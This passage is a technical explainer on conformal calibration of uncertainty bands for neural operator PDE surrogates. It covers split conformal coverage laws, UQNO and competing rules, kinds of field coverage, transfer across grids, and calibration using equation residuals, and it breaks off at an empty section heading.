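Take nine calibration errors of 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4, 1.8 and 2.5 kilopascals, and let α = 0.2. Then k = 0.8 × 10 = 8, and the interval is û ± 1.8. The error on the next input is unknown, but it will be a tenth number alongside these nine. If nothing distinguishes the new example from the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the eighth-smallest calibration error only if it comes ninth or tenth, which has a probability of 2/10. In general,

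P(S_new ≤ k-th smallest of n scores) = k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α

This completes the proof for the case without ties, and ties can only raise the probability. Without ties, rounding k up adds less than 1 to it, so the coverage exceeds 1 − α by less than 1/(n + 1).

The +1 counts the new example. Without it, a user with 100 calibration examples and α = 0.1 would pick the 90th smallest score and get average coverage of 90/101, or 89.1%. Under the correct rule, the user picks the 91st and gets 90.1%.

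The argument needs one assumption, exchangeability, which means that swapping calibration and test examples does not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. So are solved fields split at random into a calibration set and a test set, even though they are not independent, because a field that goes into one set cannot go into the other. Training examples are not exchangeable with new inputs, because the network has been fitted to them. An optimiser that chooses its own inputs also breaks the assumption.

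The proof does not depend on the network's accuracy, so the guarantee holds even for a network that predicts zero pressure everywhere. A bad network has large calibration errors, which make the interval wide. The guarantee also holds for small calibration sets and for errors that are far from Gaussian. Ma and colleagues add that the training data may come from a different distribution than the calibration and test data.

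### From one number to a whole field

To let the band follow the shape of the raw uncertainty estimate, the user divides each error by that estimate before ranking. For a field, this gives a ratio at every grid point:

r(x) = |u(x) − û(x)| / s(x)

A ratio of 3 means the raw estimate would have to triple for the band to reach the true value at x. Each solved field counts as only one calibration example, so the user has to reduce its ratios to a single score.

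Stent and Boullé, in *Conformal Uncertainty Quantification Guarantees for Neural Operators*, score each field by a high quantile of its ratios. Let γ be the share of points the band may miss. The score S is the smallest multiplier λ for which the band û(x) ± λ s(x) contains the true value on at least a share 1 − γ of the points. On a grid of M points, S is the kth smallest ratio, where k is (1 − γ)M rounded up. On a 12 by 12 grid with γ = 0.1, this is the 130th smallest of 144 ratios, so the band may miss up to 14 points.

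This choice turns a question about fields into one about numbers. The share of points in a field at which the true value lies inside the band is the field's containment fraction. It reaches 1 − γ with a multiplier λ exactly when the field's score is at most λ. The rest is the same as before. The user computes the scores S_1 … S_n of the calibration fields and takes the k-th smallest as the multiplier, again with k equal to (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. If the calibration fields and the new field are exchangeable, then

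P(containment fraction of the new field ≥ 1 − γ) ≥ k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α

With both tolerances at 0.1, the band covers at least 90% of the points in at least 90% of new fields, on average. The guarantee does not limit how far the missed points fall outside the band. Other definitions of coverage give different guarantees, for example that the band covers every point at once. For vector outputs such as velocity, the band at each point is a ball around the prediction, and the same proof applies.

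The raw estimate can come from any method that produces a value at each point. Stent and Boullé use a second neural operator, trained with the pinball loss. They typically use about 60% of the solved examples to train the predictor, 30% to train this error estimator and 10% to calibrate. Monte Carlo dropout would not need the set for training an error estimator.

The guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the raw estimate, but the width of the band does. Suppose the error is 0.01 on 80% of the area of every field and 0.10 on the remaining 20%, and γ = 0.1. A raw estimate that equals the error everywhere gives ratios of 1, a multiplier of 1 and an average half-width of 0.028. A raw estimate of 0.01 everywhere gives a ratio of 1 on 80% of the area and 10 on the rest. Because 20% is more than γ, the multiplier is 10 and the half-width is 0.10 everywhere, about 3.6 times the first band's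 average.

Even a score made of random noise gives valid coverage, but the resulting prediction sets are useless (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021, *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*).

If the raw estimate s(x) is exactly zero at a point where the network makes an error, the ratio of error to estimate is infinite. If this happens at too many points in too many fields, the multiplier is infinite too. Stent and Boullé therefore end their error estimator with a function that returns only positive values. An infinite multiplier can also be a sign that someone forgot to reactivate dropout before calibrating. If dropout is active during calibration but not afterwards, the multiplier looks normal but the band has zero width.

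### How many examples are enough?

With n = 99 and α = 0.1, k = 0.9 × 100 = 90. The user solves 99 fields, computes a score for each, and takes the 90th smallest score as the multiplier. If that score is 1.6, the user multiplies every later raw estimate by 1.6. The guaranteed coverage is at least 90/100 = 0.90, and exactly 0.90 if there are no ties.

This figure is an average over all the calibration sets the user might have drawn. A different set of 99 fields would have given a different multiplier, perhaps 1.5 or 1.8, and therefore a different coverage. After calibration, the band's coverage is fixed, but the user does not know its value.

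The way this coverage varies between calibration sets follows a known law. Let F(λ) be the share of all possible test fields whose score is at most λ. The coverage of a calibrated band is then F of the chosen multiplier. If the scores are independent draws from a continuous distribution, applying F to them produces n independent random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The coverage is the k-th smallest of these, and such a number follows a Beta distribution:

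coverage given the calibration set ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k)

mean = k/(n + 1)

variance = k(n + 1 − k) / ((n + 1)²(n + 2))

The distribution of the band's coverage does not depend on the distribution of the errors, so it is the same for any network and any equation. For n = 99 it is Beta(90, 10), with a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.030. A calibration set that puts coverage two standard deviations below the mean therefore gives a band with coverage of about 0.84.

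The following figures apply the law to other sizes of calibration set at α = 0.1:

| Calibration fields | Rank k | Mean coverage | Standard deviation | Chance that coverage is below 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | None | 1 (infinite band) | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.090 | 23% |
| 99 | 90 | 0.90 | 0.030 | 6% |
| 500 | 451 | 0.90 | 0.013 | Below 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 901 | 0.90 | 0.009 | Below 0.1% |

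Going from 99 to 500 calibration examples leaves the average coverage almost unchanged but cuts its spread by more than half. The standard deviation shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes about four times as many solver runs. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 calibration examples for most purposes, which typically gives coverage between 0.88 and 0.92. Getting that many is much harder when each example takes hours to solve than when a library of labelled photographs is available.

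With eight examples, the rule asks for the ninth smallest of eight scores, which does not exist. No other choice would help. The new field has a one in nine chance of having the largest score of all nine, so even a multiplier equal to the largest calibration score would fail 11% of the time, and the user allowed only 10%. The rule then sets the multiplier to infinity. The resulting band contains every possible value, which satisfies the guarantee and tells the user nothing. The smallest calibration set that gives a finite band has 1/α − 1 examples, rounded up, which means nine for α = 0.1 and 99 for α = 0.01. (Chin gives the minimum for α = 0.1 as ten, which is one too many.)

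Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* that an average over calibration sets is of little use to an engineer who has only one set. In their simulation with 100 calibration examples and a target of 0.90, about 46% of the calibrated intervals had coverage below 0.90, and about 10% had coverage below 0.86. They propose using the Beta law to choose the rank instead, so that coverage exceeds a stated minimum with a stated confidence.

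The rule is stated for single numbers, but it carries over to fields because each field has only one score. To be 90% confident of at least 0.90 coverage with 99 fields, the user would pick the 94th smallest score instead of the 90th. This makes the band wider, with an average coverage of 0.94. This guarantee seems better when one calibrated surrogate will stay in use for years.

Chin reports 89.1% coverage from 200 calibration examples against a 90% target. Ordinary variation can explain the shortfall. If each example contributes one independent score, the Beta law gives coverage a standard deviation of 2.1 percentage points for n = 200, so 89.1% is less than half a standard deviation below the mean. Chin attributes the shortfall to a gap of 1/(n + 1), but that term limits how far the average coverage can rise above the target, so it cannot explain a result below it.

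The guaranteed coverage is an average over test inputs as well as calibration sets. Angelopoulos and Bates illustrate this with two groups that make up 90% and 10% of a population. If the prediction sets always contain the truth for the large group and never for the small one, the overall coverage is exactly 90%. In the Darcy problem, the small group might be rocks with a thin, highly permeable channel, and the band could fail on all of them without violating the guarantee.

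Without further assumptions, no method can guarantee useful coverage for every individual input. If the inputs fall into groups known in advance, the user can calibrate each group separately, but each group then needs at least nine calibration examples of its own at α = 0.1, and preferably many more.

### UQNO and its correction for sampled points

Ma and colleagues brought conformal prediction to neural operators in 2024 with the uncertainty-quantified neural operator, or UQNO. It adds a calibration step to their predictor and its error estimator, which is trained with pinball loss. Duruisseaux and colleagues include UQNO in the NeuralOperator software library, with an example script for Darcy flow. Stent and Boullé kept UQNO's design but changed the calibration rule.

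UQNO's guarantee covers the continuous domain, but calibration can check the band only at the m points where the solver reported a value. If those points are a random sample of the domain, the band may by chance contain the true value at a larger fraction of them than of the whole domain. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average of independent draws, the probability that the sample overstates the fraction for the whole domain by more than t is at most exp(−2mt²).

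UQNO allows for this in two places. It raises the required share of points from 1 − γ to 1 − γ + t, and it lowers the allowed failure probability from α to α − exp(−2mt²). The second quantity has to stay positive, which requires

t > √( ln(1/α) / (2m) )

At α = 0.1, t must exceed 0.089 on a 12 by 12 grid and 0.013 on an 84 by 84 grid. If γ is also 0.1, t cannot exceed 0.1, because the band would then have to cover more than 100% of the points. On the coarse grid, t must therefore lie between 0.089 and 0.1. At t = 0.1, the score is the largest ratio in the field, so the band has to cover all 144 points, and the allowed failure probability falls from 0.10 to 0.044. On the finer grid, t = 0.015 is enough. The band then has to cover 91.5% of the points in about 94% of fields, which is much closer to the 90% of points in 90% of fields that the user asked for.

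Stent and Boullé object that Hoeffding's inequality requires points drawn independently at random, while Fourier neural operators normally run on fixed, evenly spaced grids. On such grids, the correction is unproven but still widens the band. Their own rule needs no correction because its guarantee covers only the points of the calibration grid. This guarantee is weaker than the one UQNO is meant to provide, so part of the reduction in width comes from guaranteeing less.

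### UQNO against uncalibrated estimates

Ma and colleagues tested UQNO on two problems. For Darcy flow, they had 5,000 training examples on the 421 by 421 grid. For the air pressure on car bodies, they had 500, each with 3,586 surface points. In both cases, they aimed for 98% of test fields to have a containment fraction of at least 1 − γ. They used a strict and a loose value of γ for each problem. The strict value was 0.02 for Darcy flow and 0.04 for the cars, where 0.02 was impossible because t has to exceed 0.023 with so few surface points.

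The comparison included Monte Carlo dropout, a deep ensemble and a Laplace approximation. Each cell below gives the band's average half-width, then the share of test fields that met the requirement. The figures are from the version published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*.

| Method | Darcy, γ = 0.02 | Darcy, γ = 0.1 | Cars, γ = 0.04 | Cars, γ = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.00108; 99.5% | 0.00108; 100% | 0.123; 18.9% | 0.123; 66.7% |
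| Deep ensemble | 0.00075; 32.2% | 0.00075; 90.2% | 0.430; 74.8% | 0.430; 96.4% |
| Laplace approximation | 0.03453; 100% | 0.03453; 100% | 1.947; 94.6% | 1.947; 94.6% |
| UQNO | 0.00062; 98.6% | 0.00045; 99.8% | 0.551; 98.2% | 0.400; 100% |

UQNO met the target in all four settings and was the only method to do so on the cars. On Darcy flow, it also had the narrowest band. Training UQNO took about two hours for Darcy flow and six for the cars. Dropout and the ensemble each took about ten hours for Darcy flow and thirty for the cars, because Ma and colleagues trained ten networks for each method.

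UQNO only narrowly meets its target on the cars at the strict setting. The percentages are all consistent with a test set of 111 cars. If that is the size, 98.2% means that two cars failed, and a third failure would have put UQNO below its target.

According to the paper's text, UQNO's band for Darcy flow is 1.52 times tighter than dropout's, but the published table gives a factor of 1.7 at the strict setting and 2.4 at the loose one. The 1.52 seems to be left over from the first preprint, in which Ma and colleagues reported a half-width of 0.00069 for dropout. That is 1.53 times UQNO's 0.00045.

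A more serious limitation is that only UQNO adjusted its band to the target. The other three bands have the same widths at both values of γ, so they were evidently the raw output of each method. Dividing the calibration errors by dropout's estimate and ranking the scores would give a dropout band with the same kind of guarantee. The same procedure would shrink the Laplace band on Darcy flow, where it was much wider than the errors, to the width the calibration errors required. The experiment demonstrates the value of calibration, but it doesn't establish that a second neural operator is the best raw estimate to calibrate. The published example fields offer some support for that, since UQNO's estimate followed the pattern of the true error on a Darcy field, whereas dropout missed the region where the error was large.

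### Two calibration rules on the same networks

To isolate the effect of the calibration rule, Stent and Boullé applied their own rule and UQNO's to the same trained networks and calibration sets. For Darcy flow, they used 2,000 fields to train the predictor, 1,000 to train the error estimator, 500 for calibration and 1,000 for testing. They trained a new pair of networks at each of six resolutions, from 12 by 12 to 84 by 84. For a swirling fluid governed by the Navier–Stokes equations, they used 5,000, 3,000, 1,000 and 1,000 fields for the same four purposes, at three resolutions up to 64 by 64. They set both tolerances to 0.1 throughout and ran all the experiments on a laptop without a graphics processor.

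Since both rules multiply the same s(x), the ratio of their multipliers is also the ratio of their band widths:

| Problem | Grid | Multiplier, Stent and Boullé | Multiplier, UQNO rule | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darcy flow | 12 × 12 | 1.84 | 4.38 | 2.37 |
| Darcy flow | 84 × 84 | 1.54 | 1.79 | 1.16 |
| Navier–Stokes | 16 × 16 | 1.92 | 3.42 | 1.78 |
| Navier–Stokes | 64 × 64 | 1.72 | 2.11 | 1.23 |

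The gap narrows as the grid becomes finer, as the formula for t predicts. It does not close at any resolution they tried.

All the multipliers are well above 1, even though the error estimator was trained with the pinball loss to cover 90% of points. This is partly because the training target is 90% of the points pooled across all the training fields. A band that met this target would cover more than 90% of the points in some fields and less in others. The band has to be wider to cover at least 90% of the points in nine fields out of ten, even if the estimator is well trained.

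To measure coverage, Stent and Boullé pooled the calibration and test fields, randomly re-split them 3,000 times, and recalibrated each time. For Darcy flow, each split had 500 calibration fields and 1,000 test fields. Coverage centred on the target of 0.90 with their rule. With the UQNO rule, it was concentrated near 0.98 on the 60 by 60 grid and was practically 1 on the coarsest grid.

A coverage of 0.98 is too high to be explained by chance. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) shows that coverage measured on a finite test set follows a beta-binomial distribution. This is slightly wider than the Beta distribution because the finite test set adds noise. With 500 calibration fields and 1,000 test fields, the standard deviation rises from 0.013 to 0.016, so 0.98 is about five standard deviations above the target.

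Whether this excess is a fault depends on what the user wants. On the 60 by 60 grid, the UQNO rule made the band 17% wider and reduced the share of failing fields from about 10% to about 2%, which many engineers would accept. But they could get a similar band from the simpler rule by setting α to 0.02, and they would then have chosen the lower failure rate explicitly. With the UQNO rule, the excess depends on the number of grid points, so the same α produces different safety margins on grids of different sizes.

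The Navier–Stokes results also confirm that the guarantee doesn't require an accurate network. The predictor had a relative error of about 13%, and the coverage still followed the predicted law.

The close match between the 3,000 coverages and the beta-binomial curve, which Stent and Boullé present as a verification of their theorem, is weaker evidence than it looks. The beta-binomial law follows from exchangeability alone when there are no ties, and shuffling the pooled fields makes them exchangeable. Correct code would therefore produce the match for any network and any data. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend the same shuffling test for finding errors in an implementation. The test cannot show whether the inputs a surrogate receives in use will be exchangeable with those in the pool.

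## What does it mean for a whole field to be covered?

A band around a single number either contains the true value or misses it. A band around a field can contain the truth at some points and miss it at others, so "90% coverage" has several possible meanings. With w for the containment fraction of a new field, the three main guarantees are:

Cellwise: average of w ≥ 1 − α

Fraction of field: P(w ≥ 1 − γ) ≥ 1 − α

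Simultaneous: P(w = 1) ≥ 1 − α

Cellwise coverage is the share of all point-and-field pairs that the band covers. Fraction-of-field coverage is the share of fields in which the band covers at least a required fraction of the points. This is the target of both UQNO and the rule of Stent and Boullé. Simultaneous coverage is the share of fields in which the band covers every point.

### One hundred fields

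Suppose a user tests a band on 100 fields. It covers 90 of them completely and misses the other ten at every point. Cellwise coverage is 90%, although ten predictions are wrong everywhere. Very different patterns give the same figure:

| Pattern in 100 fields | Cellwise | Fraction of field, γ = 0.1 | Simultaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 fields covered everywhere, 10 missed everywhere | 90% | 90% | 90% |
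| 50 fields covered everywhere, 50 covered at 80% of points | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| Every field covered at 90% of points | 90% | 100% | 0% |

A user therefore cannot tell from cellwise coverage how many predictions are bad, but can from the other two counts, because they score each field as a pass or a fail. At α = 0.1, one field in ten can still fail, and a field that fails may fail everywhere.

A very strict cellwise guarantee does limit the number of bad fields. If on average at most 1% of points are uncovered, then at most 10% of fields have more than 10% of their points uncovered, because otherwise those fields alone would push the average above 1%. In general, a cellwise guarantee with failure rate α × γ implies the fraction-of-field guarantee for α and γ. Conversely, a fraction-of-field guarantee with both tolerances at 0.1 ensures only that at least 81% (0.9 × 0.9) of points are covered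 on average.

### Pooling points from many fields

*Conformalized-DeepONet* (Moya, Mollaali and colleagues, 2024) calibrates cellwise. Each calibration example consists of an input function, one location and the true value there. The split conformal procedure treats that value as a single number, so its guarantee applies to a random location in a random field.

They tried two kinds of raw estimate. Prob-DeepONet predicts a mean and a standard deviation, and calibration multiplies the standard deviation. Quantile-DeepONet predicts a lower and an upper limit directly. Its nonconformity score is the distance by which the true value lies outside those limits, counted as negative if it lies inside, and calibration moves both limits outwards or inwards by the same amount everywhere. With a target of 95%, the average coverage over 100 test solutions was:

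| Problem | Prob-DeepONet, raw | Prob-DeepONet, calibrated | Quantile-DeepONet, raw | Quantile-DeepONet, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 3.8% | 94.7% | 55.3% | 95.9% |
| Diffusion and reaction | 9.0% | 96.3% | 83.1% | 95.6% |
| Burgers' equation | 7.8% | 94.9% | 72.9% | 96.0% |

Calibration corrected even the worst raw estimate, but only by making the interval much wider. If the pendulum errors divided by the predicted standard deviation were Gaussian, the interval had to grow about 41-fold to raise coverage from 3.8% to 95%.

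Moya and colleagues also computed Quantile-DeepONet's coverage separately for each pendulum solution and found that the values clustered around 95%. They describe this as expected, but the theorem guarantees only the average coverage. With another network or problem, the average could be the same even if the bands missed some solutions entirely.

Stent and Boullé put several papers by Gopakumar and colleagues, including one on neural weather models, in the same cellwise group. They say these methods pool the scores from every grid point of every calibration field and take a single quantile. Each field still counts as only one example, so with n calibration fields on the same grid, the multiplier should cover at least (1 − α)(n + 1)/n of the pooled points. For n = 99 and α = 0.1, this is 90.9%.

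### A separate multiplier at every location

The conformalized randomized-prior operator, which Garg and Chakraborty (2024), in *Distribution free uncertainty quantification in neuroscience-inspired deep operators*, introduced, calibrates each location separately. Its raw estimate is the spread of ten networks, each trained together with a fixed, untrained "prior" network. For location x_j, the method collects the ratios of error to spread at that location from all n calibration fields and takes the k-th smallest as the multiplier λ_j. An 85 by 85 Darcy grid therefore has 7,225 multipliers. The guarantee is

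P(true value at x_j lies inside the band) ≥ 1 − α, for every location x_j

Coverage at every location is a stronger requirement than cellwise coverage, because good coverage in the middle of the field cannot compensate for poor coverage near the edge. It is useful when the raw estimate is consistently too small in one region. It still doesn't limit how much of an individual field the band can miss. A band that misses the same ten fields out of 100 at every point has 90% coverage at every location. The method also needs locations that correspond from one field to the next, which is a problem for car bodies of different shapes.

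On Darcy flow, with a target of 95%, the raw intervals covered 72% of the values on average and 4% at the worst location. After calibration, average coverage was 99.5% and no location was below 95%. Garg and Chakraborty compare this with calibrated quantile networks, which averaged 95.1% but fell below 95% at 2,668 of the 7,225 locations. They conclude that calibration needs a good raw estimate to reach the target everywhere.

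The figures suggest instead that the quantile networks' shortfalls are due to chance. With 100 calibration fields, the split conformal rule should give an average coverage of 96/101, or 95.0%, almost exactly what the networks achieved. If the same rule was applied location by location, a correctly calibrated location has a 37% probability of scoring below 95% on 100 test fields, and 2,668 of the 7,225 locations (37%) did. For the Burgers experiment, with 50 calibration fields, the same calculation gives 26%, and the observed share was 265 of 1,024 (26%).

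The average coverage of 99.5% needs explaining. The published algorithm multiplies the band by an additional factor z, which depends on the desired confidence level and would be 1.96 for a 95% Gaussian interval, but the calibration scores do not include this factor. If the experiments followed the published formula, the bands were about twice as wide as the guarantee requires, which would explain why no location fell short.

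Garg and Chakraborty also compared their band widths with those of an early version of UQNO, on simulated waves at several frequencies. For the real part of the wave at 9 hertz, their average width was 0.05 and UQNO's was 0.23, but their prediction was also much more accurate. At 1 hertz, where the two predictions were about equally accurate, the widths were 0.34 for their method and 0.49 for UQNO. They argue that UQNO's single multiplier for the whole field may make its band too wide in some places. The two methods also differed in their raw estimates and guarantees, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of separate multipliers.

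### Covering every point at once

For simultaneous coverage, the score of a field is its largest ratio of error to raw estimate:

S = max over x of |u(x) − û(x)| / s(x)

The rest of the procedure is unchanged, but a single badly predicted point now determines a field's score. How much this widens the band depends on how closely the errors at different points are related. Suppose the ratio at each point follows a Gaussian distribution with the correct scale, and there are enough calibration fields to ignore sampling error. The multipliers for α = γ = 0.1 are then:

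| Errors within a field | Cellwise | Fraction of field | Simultaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same ratio at every point | 1.64 | 1.64 | 1.64 |
| Independent, 12 × 12 grid | 1.64 | 1.80 | 3.38 |
| Independent, 421 × 421 grid | 1.64 | 1.65 | 4.99 |

Real errors lie between these extremes, because neighbouring points tend to be wrong together. They can also be much larger than a Gaussian distribution would suggest, for example next to a jump in permeability. On the 12 by 12 Darcy grid, UQNO's rule required its band to cover nearly every point. The band was 2.4 times as wide as Stent and Boullé's, which gives a rough idea of how much this requirement widens it, although part of the difference comes from UQNO's lower failure probability.

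Gray and colleagues (2025) construct simultaneous prediction sets from a reduced representation of the error. A few numbers, such as the strengths of the ten most common error patterns, can describe most of a smooth error field. A region of allowed values for those numbers then corresponds to a set of allowed fields. Such a set can rule out implausible combinations of errors even when each error fits inside a pointwise band. The patterns never capture the whole error, so a guarantee for the full field also needs an allowance for the remainder.

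Stent and Boullé object that a simultaneous band has to accommodate the worst location on the grid and may be too wide to be informative on difficult problems. Their experiments include no simultaneous method, so they don't show how often this happens.

### Does a band survive a change of grid?

All these guarantees apply to the grid on which the user computed the scores. Neural operators can run on other grids, but the calibration may not carry over.

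Millard, Lindemann and Baheri (2025), in *Split Conformal Prediction in the Function Space with Neural Operators*, try to extend the guarantee from grid values to the underlying function. They use the distance between whole fields instead of a band. The score is

S = ‖û − u‖ / ‖û‖

and the prediction set contains every field whose relative distance from the prediction is at most a calibrated radius τ. Like the usual relative L2 error, this distance can hide a large error in a small area, so the set does not limit the error at any particular point.

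The distance weights each grid point by the area of its cell, which matters when the points are unevenly spaced. On a Poisson problem, the radius was 0.0281 on a uniform grid and 0.0328 on a grid with points crowded towards the boundary. Area weights reduced the radius on the crowded grid to 0.0308. Uneven spacing also affects a guarantee that covers a fraction of the field, because 90% of the points may cover much more or less than 90% of the area. Stent and Boullé's theorem lets the user weight the points by area for this kind of guarantee too.

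To get from grid values to functions, Millard and colleagues assume that the discretization map P, which replaces a function with its values on the grid, roughly preserves distances. For constants c₁ and c₂ and any two functions u and v,

c₁ ‖u − v‖ ≤ ‖P(u) − P(v)‖ ≤ c₂ ‖u − v‖, with 0 < c₁ ≤ 1 ≤ c₂

If the grid values of the prediction and the truth are within τ of each other, the functions themselves are within τ/c₁, so the guarantee also holds for the functions with a slightly larger radius. Millard and colleagues set c₁ to 1 in their experiments because their grids are fine.

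The smoothness of PDE solutions, the stated justification for this assumption, is not enough on its own. On a grid with spacing 1/N, the wave sin(Nπx) is zero at every grid point. Adding it to a field changes the function but none of the grid values, so c₁ would have to be 0. The assumption is reasonable only if neither the true fields nor the predictions contain appreciable waves that short, and calibration data from a single grid cannot confirm this.

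Even if the assumption holds, the network may be less accurate on the new grid. Millard and colleagues therefore divide the radius into three parts, where d is the number of grid points:

τ(d) ≈ ε_disc(d) + ε_cal + ε_misspec(d)

The discretization part ε_disc is the error from representing a function by d values, and it shrinks as the grid gets finer. The calibration part ε_cal comes from having only n calibration fields and shrinks like 1/√n. The misspecification part ε_misspec is the network's error at the grid's resolution, and it can grow on a grid the network was not trained on. The sum of the three parts is a rule of thumb rather than a theorem.

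They found no practical way to derive the misspecification part, so they estimate the trend in the whole radius. They calibrate at several resolutions above the training resolution, fit a straight line to the logarithm of the radius, and extend it to the target resolution R:

τ(R) = exp(mR + b)

Here m and b are the fitted slope and intercept. With a target of 90%, the results at the finer resolution were:

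| Problem | Original radius | Coverage | Corrected radius | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darcy flow in one dimension | 0.00771 | 87.8% | 0.00811 | 90.9% |
| Poisson in two dimensions | 0.09659 | 19.9% | 0.10767 | 74.9% |

On the Poisson problem, an 11% increase in the radius raised coverage by 55 percentage points. More than half of the test fields therefore had errors in the narrow range between the two radii. When errors vary this little between fields, a small loss of accuracy on a new grid can remove most of the coverage. The corrected radius has no formal guarantee. Millard and colleagues also note that choosing which resolutions to fit requires prior knowledge of how the radius behaves.

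Coverage can also drop on coarser grids. In the one-dimensional Darcy problem, a radius calibrated for 90% coverage on 1,040 points covered 85% of fields on 1,536 points but only 65% on 512.

Stent and Boullé ran a harsher test on two-dimensional Darcy flow. They calibrated pointwise bands on grids from 12 by 12 to 84 by 84 and measured coverage on a 420 by 420 grid. When they ran the trained networks directly on the fine grid, coverage was zero for every calibration grid, both with their own rule and with UQNO's. When they instead ran the networks on the original grid and interpolated the prediction and the band, coverage was near zero for grids up to 42 by 42 but reached the target at 84 by 84.

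Zero coverage means that no test field had at least 90% of its points inside the band, though some points could still have been inside it. The bands were narrow, with an average half-width of about 0.0005 on the 84 by 84 grid, so a small additional error over a tenth of each field was enough to reduce coverage to zero.

Millard and colleagues' division of the radius helps explain why the two routes differ. Interpolation leaves the network on the grid it was trained for, so the only new error comes from filling in values between grid points. At 84 by 84, the band was wide enough to contain that error. Running the network directly on the fine grid still gave zero coverage, so that failure must come from the network's behaviour on an unfamiliar grid. UQNO's correction addresses only the sampling of points, so it does not fix this failure. It also widened the interpolated bands from the coarser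 grids, but not enough to restore coverage.

Garg and Chakraborty fit a Gaussian process to their location-specific multipliers and use it to estimate multipliers at the new points of a finer grid. They report much better coverage than the uncalibrated ensemble's, both from 1,024 to 2,048 points for Burgers' equation and from 85 by 85 to 141 by 141 for Darcy flow. This method does not correct for any loss of accuracy in the prediction itself on the finer grid. There, the normalized squared error of their spiking network, a version designed to save energy, barely changed for Burgers' equation but rose from 0.044% to 0.849% for Darcy flow.

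The reliable fix is to solve the calibration fields on the fine grid and compute the scores there. The training examples can stay coarse, because the ranking proof holds for any fixed predictor, including one that predicts on a coarse grid and then interpolates.

Stent and Boullé also prove that calibration remains valid if the user replaces the true continuous score with a computable upper bound. A known limit on how fast the error can change between grid points could provide one, for example. They do not construct such a bound, and warn that it would depend on the problem and might make the band very wide.

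### Which guarantee for which use?

An engineer checking the peak temperature in a metal part can't rely on a fraction-of-field band, because the hottest spot may lie in the tenth of the part that the band misses. But if a simultaneous band covers every point, the true peak lies between the maximum of its lower edge and the maximum of its upper edge.

Calibrating the peak itself is usually better. The target is then a single number, and the score is the difference between the true and predicted peaks of each calibration field. The interval does not have to allow for errors in the cooler parts of the field. If the intervals for five such quantities must all hold at once, with a total failure probability of 10%, the user can calibrate each at α = 0.02, which takes at least 49 calibration fields.

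The drag on a car is a sum over its whole surface, so the same direct approach works. A simultaneous band on the surface pressure also limits the part of the drag that comes from pressure, but this limit is usually too loose because it has to allow for errors that all push the drag in the same direction. Millard and colleagues' distance is better suited to sums and averages. On a domain of area 1, the error in the average of a field cannot exceed ‖û − u‖, so the calibrated radius also limits that error.

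A fraction-of-field guarantee is a sensible compromise for a groundwater pressure map that someone will read as a whole. It limits the number of bad maps without making every band as wide as the worst point requires. But the uncovered tenth of a map may be one connected patch, such as the area around a well. If that area matters most, Stent and Boullé's theorem lets the user count only the points inside it, or give them more weight, as long as the choice does not depend on the calibration results.

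A guarantee for each location suits a fixed point of interest, such as a weld or a sensor position. Cellwise coverage is enough for finding what share of all values in a large archive of predictions lies inside the error bands.

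## What if there are few or no solved examples to calibrate on?

Each calibration example requires a solver run, so calibration can take longer than training. In *Calibrated Physics-Informed Uncertainty Quantification*, Gopakumar, Gray and colleagues (2025) trained a surrogate for fluid flow in 3 hours and 22 minutes. Calibrating and evaluating it with 1,000 more solved examples took over five and a half hours. Calibrating on the governing equation instead cut that stage to about two minutes.

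### Ranking violations of the equation

The PDE residual is the amount by which a predicted field fails to satisfy the governing equation. For a predicted Darcy pressure û, it is

r(x) = −∇ · (a(x) ∇û(x)) − f(x)

The true pressure has a residual of zero everywhere. Computing r takes only the network's input and output and the equation itself, so nobody has to run the solver. Gopakumar and colleagues use the size of the residual as the nonconformity score:

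1. Draw n inputs from the same distribution as the inputs expected in use, and run the network on each.
2. Put each prediction into the equation, with differences between neighbouring grid points in place of slopes.
3. Take the absolute residual |r| as the score.
4. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold q, with the same k as in split conformal prediction.

Suppose the permeability is 1 everywhere, the grid spacing is 0.1, and f is 4. If the predicted pressure is 1.00 at one point and 0.99 at its four neighbours, the first term of the residual is (4 × 1.00 − 4 × 0.99)/0.1² = 4, and the residual is 0. If the network predicts 1.001 at the middle point instead, the first term rises to 4.4 and the residual is 0.4.

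The marginal version of the method ranks the residuals separately at every grid point and time step, and returns a threshold for each. The joint version judges the prediction as a whole. It divides each residual by σ(x, t), the standard deviation of the calibration scores at that point and time, and keeps the largest ratio:

S = max over x and t of |r(x, t)| / σ(x, t)

A new prediction passes if its S is no larger than the k-th smallest calibration score, so roughly a share α of ordinary predictions fail. For Burgers' equation, the joint bounds were about 50 times as wide as the marginal ones. Strictly, σ should come from a separate batch of predictions, which would need no solver runs. Computing σ from the calibration scores treats them differently from the new score, which breaks exchangeability.

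The main experiments used Fourier neural operators for waves, fluid flow and magnetohydrodynamics (the motion of an electrically conducting fluid such as plasma). The evaluation times below include producing the calibration data:

| Problem | Training | Evaluation with solved examples | Evaluation with residuals | Residuals within bounds (target 95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave equation | 38 min | 2,022 s | 32 s | 95.5% |
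| Navier–Stokes | 3 h 22 min | 20,026 s | 134 s | 95.4% |
| Magnetohydrodynamics | 5 h | 40,042 s | 482 s | 95.5% |

The saving depends on how many solved examples the user would otherwise need. Going by the Navier–Stokes figures, each solver run takes about 20 seconds, so a calibration set of 99 fields would take 33 minutes instead of five and a half hours.

Residuals are more useful when a single solver run takes a lot of computation. Gopakumar and colleagues also tested a surrogate for tokamaks, the ring-shaped devices that confine plasma for nuclear fusion. It predicts the magnetic field for a given placement of the coils about 10,000 times faster than a solver. An engineer can screen many layouts with it and use the calibrated threshold as an alarm, discarding any predicted field that violates the equilibrium equation by more than that threshold.

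### When does a small residual mean a small error?

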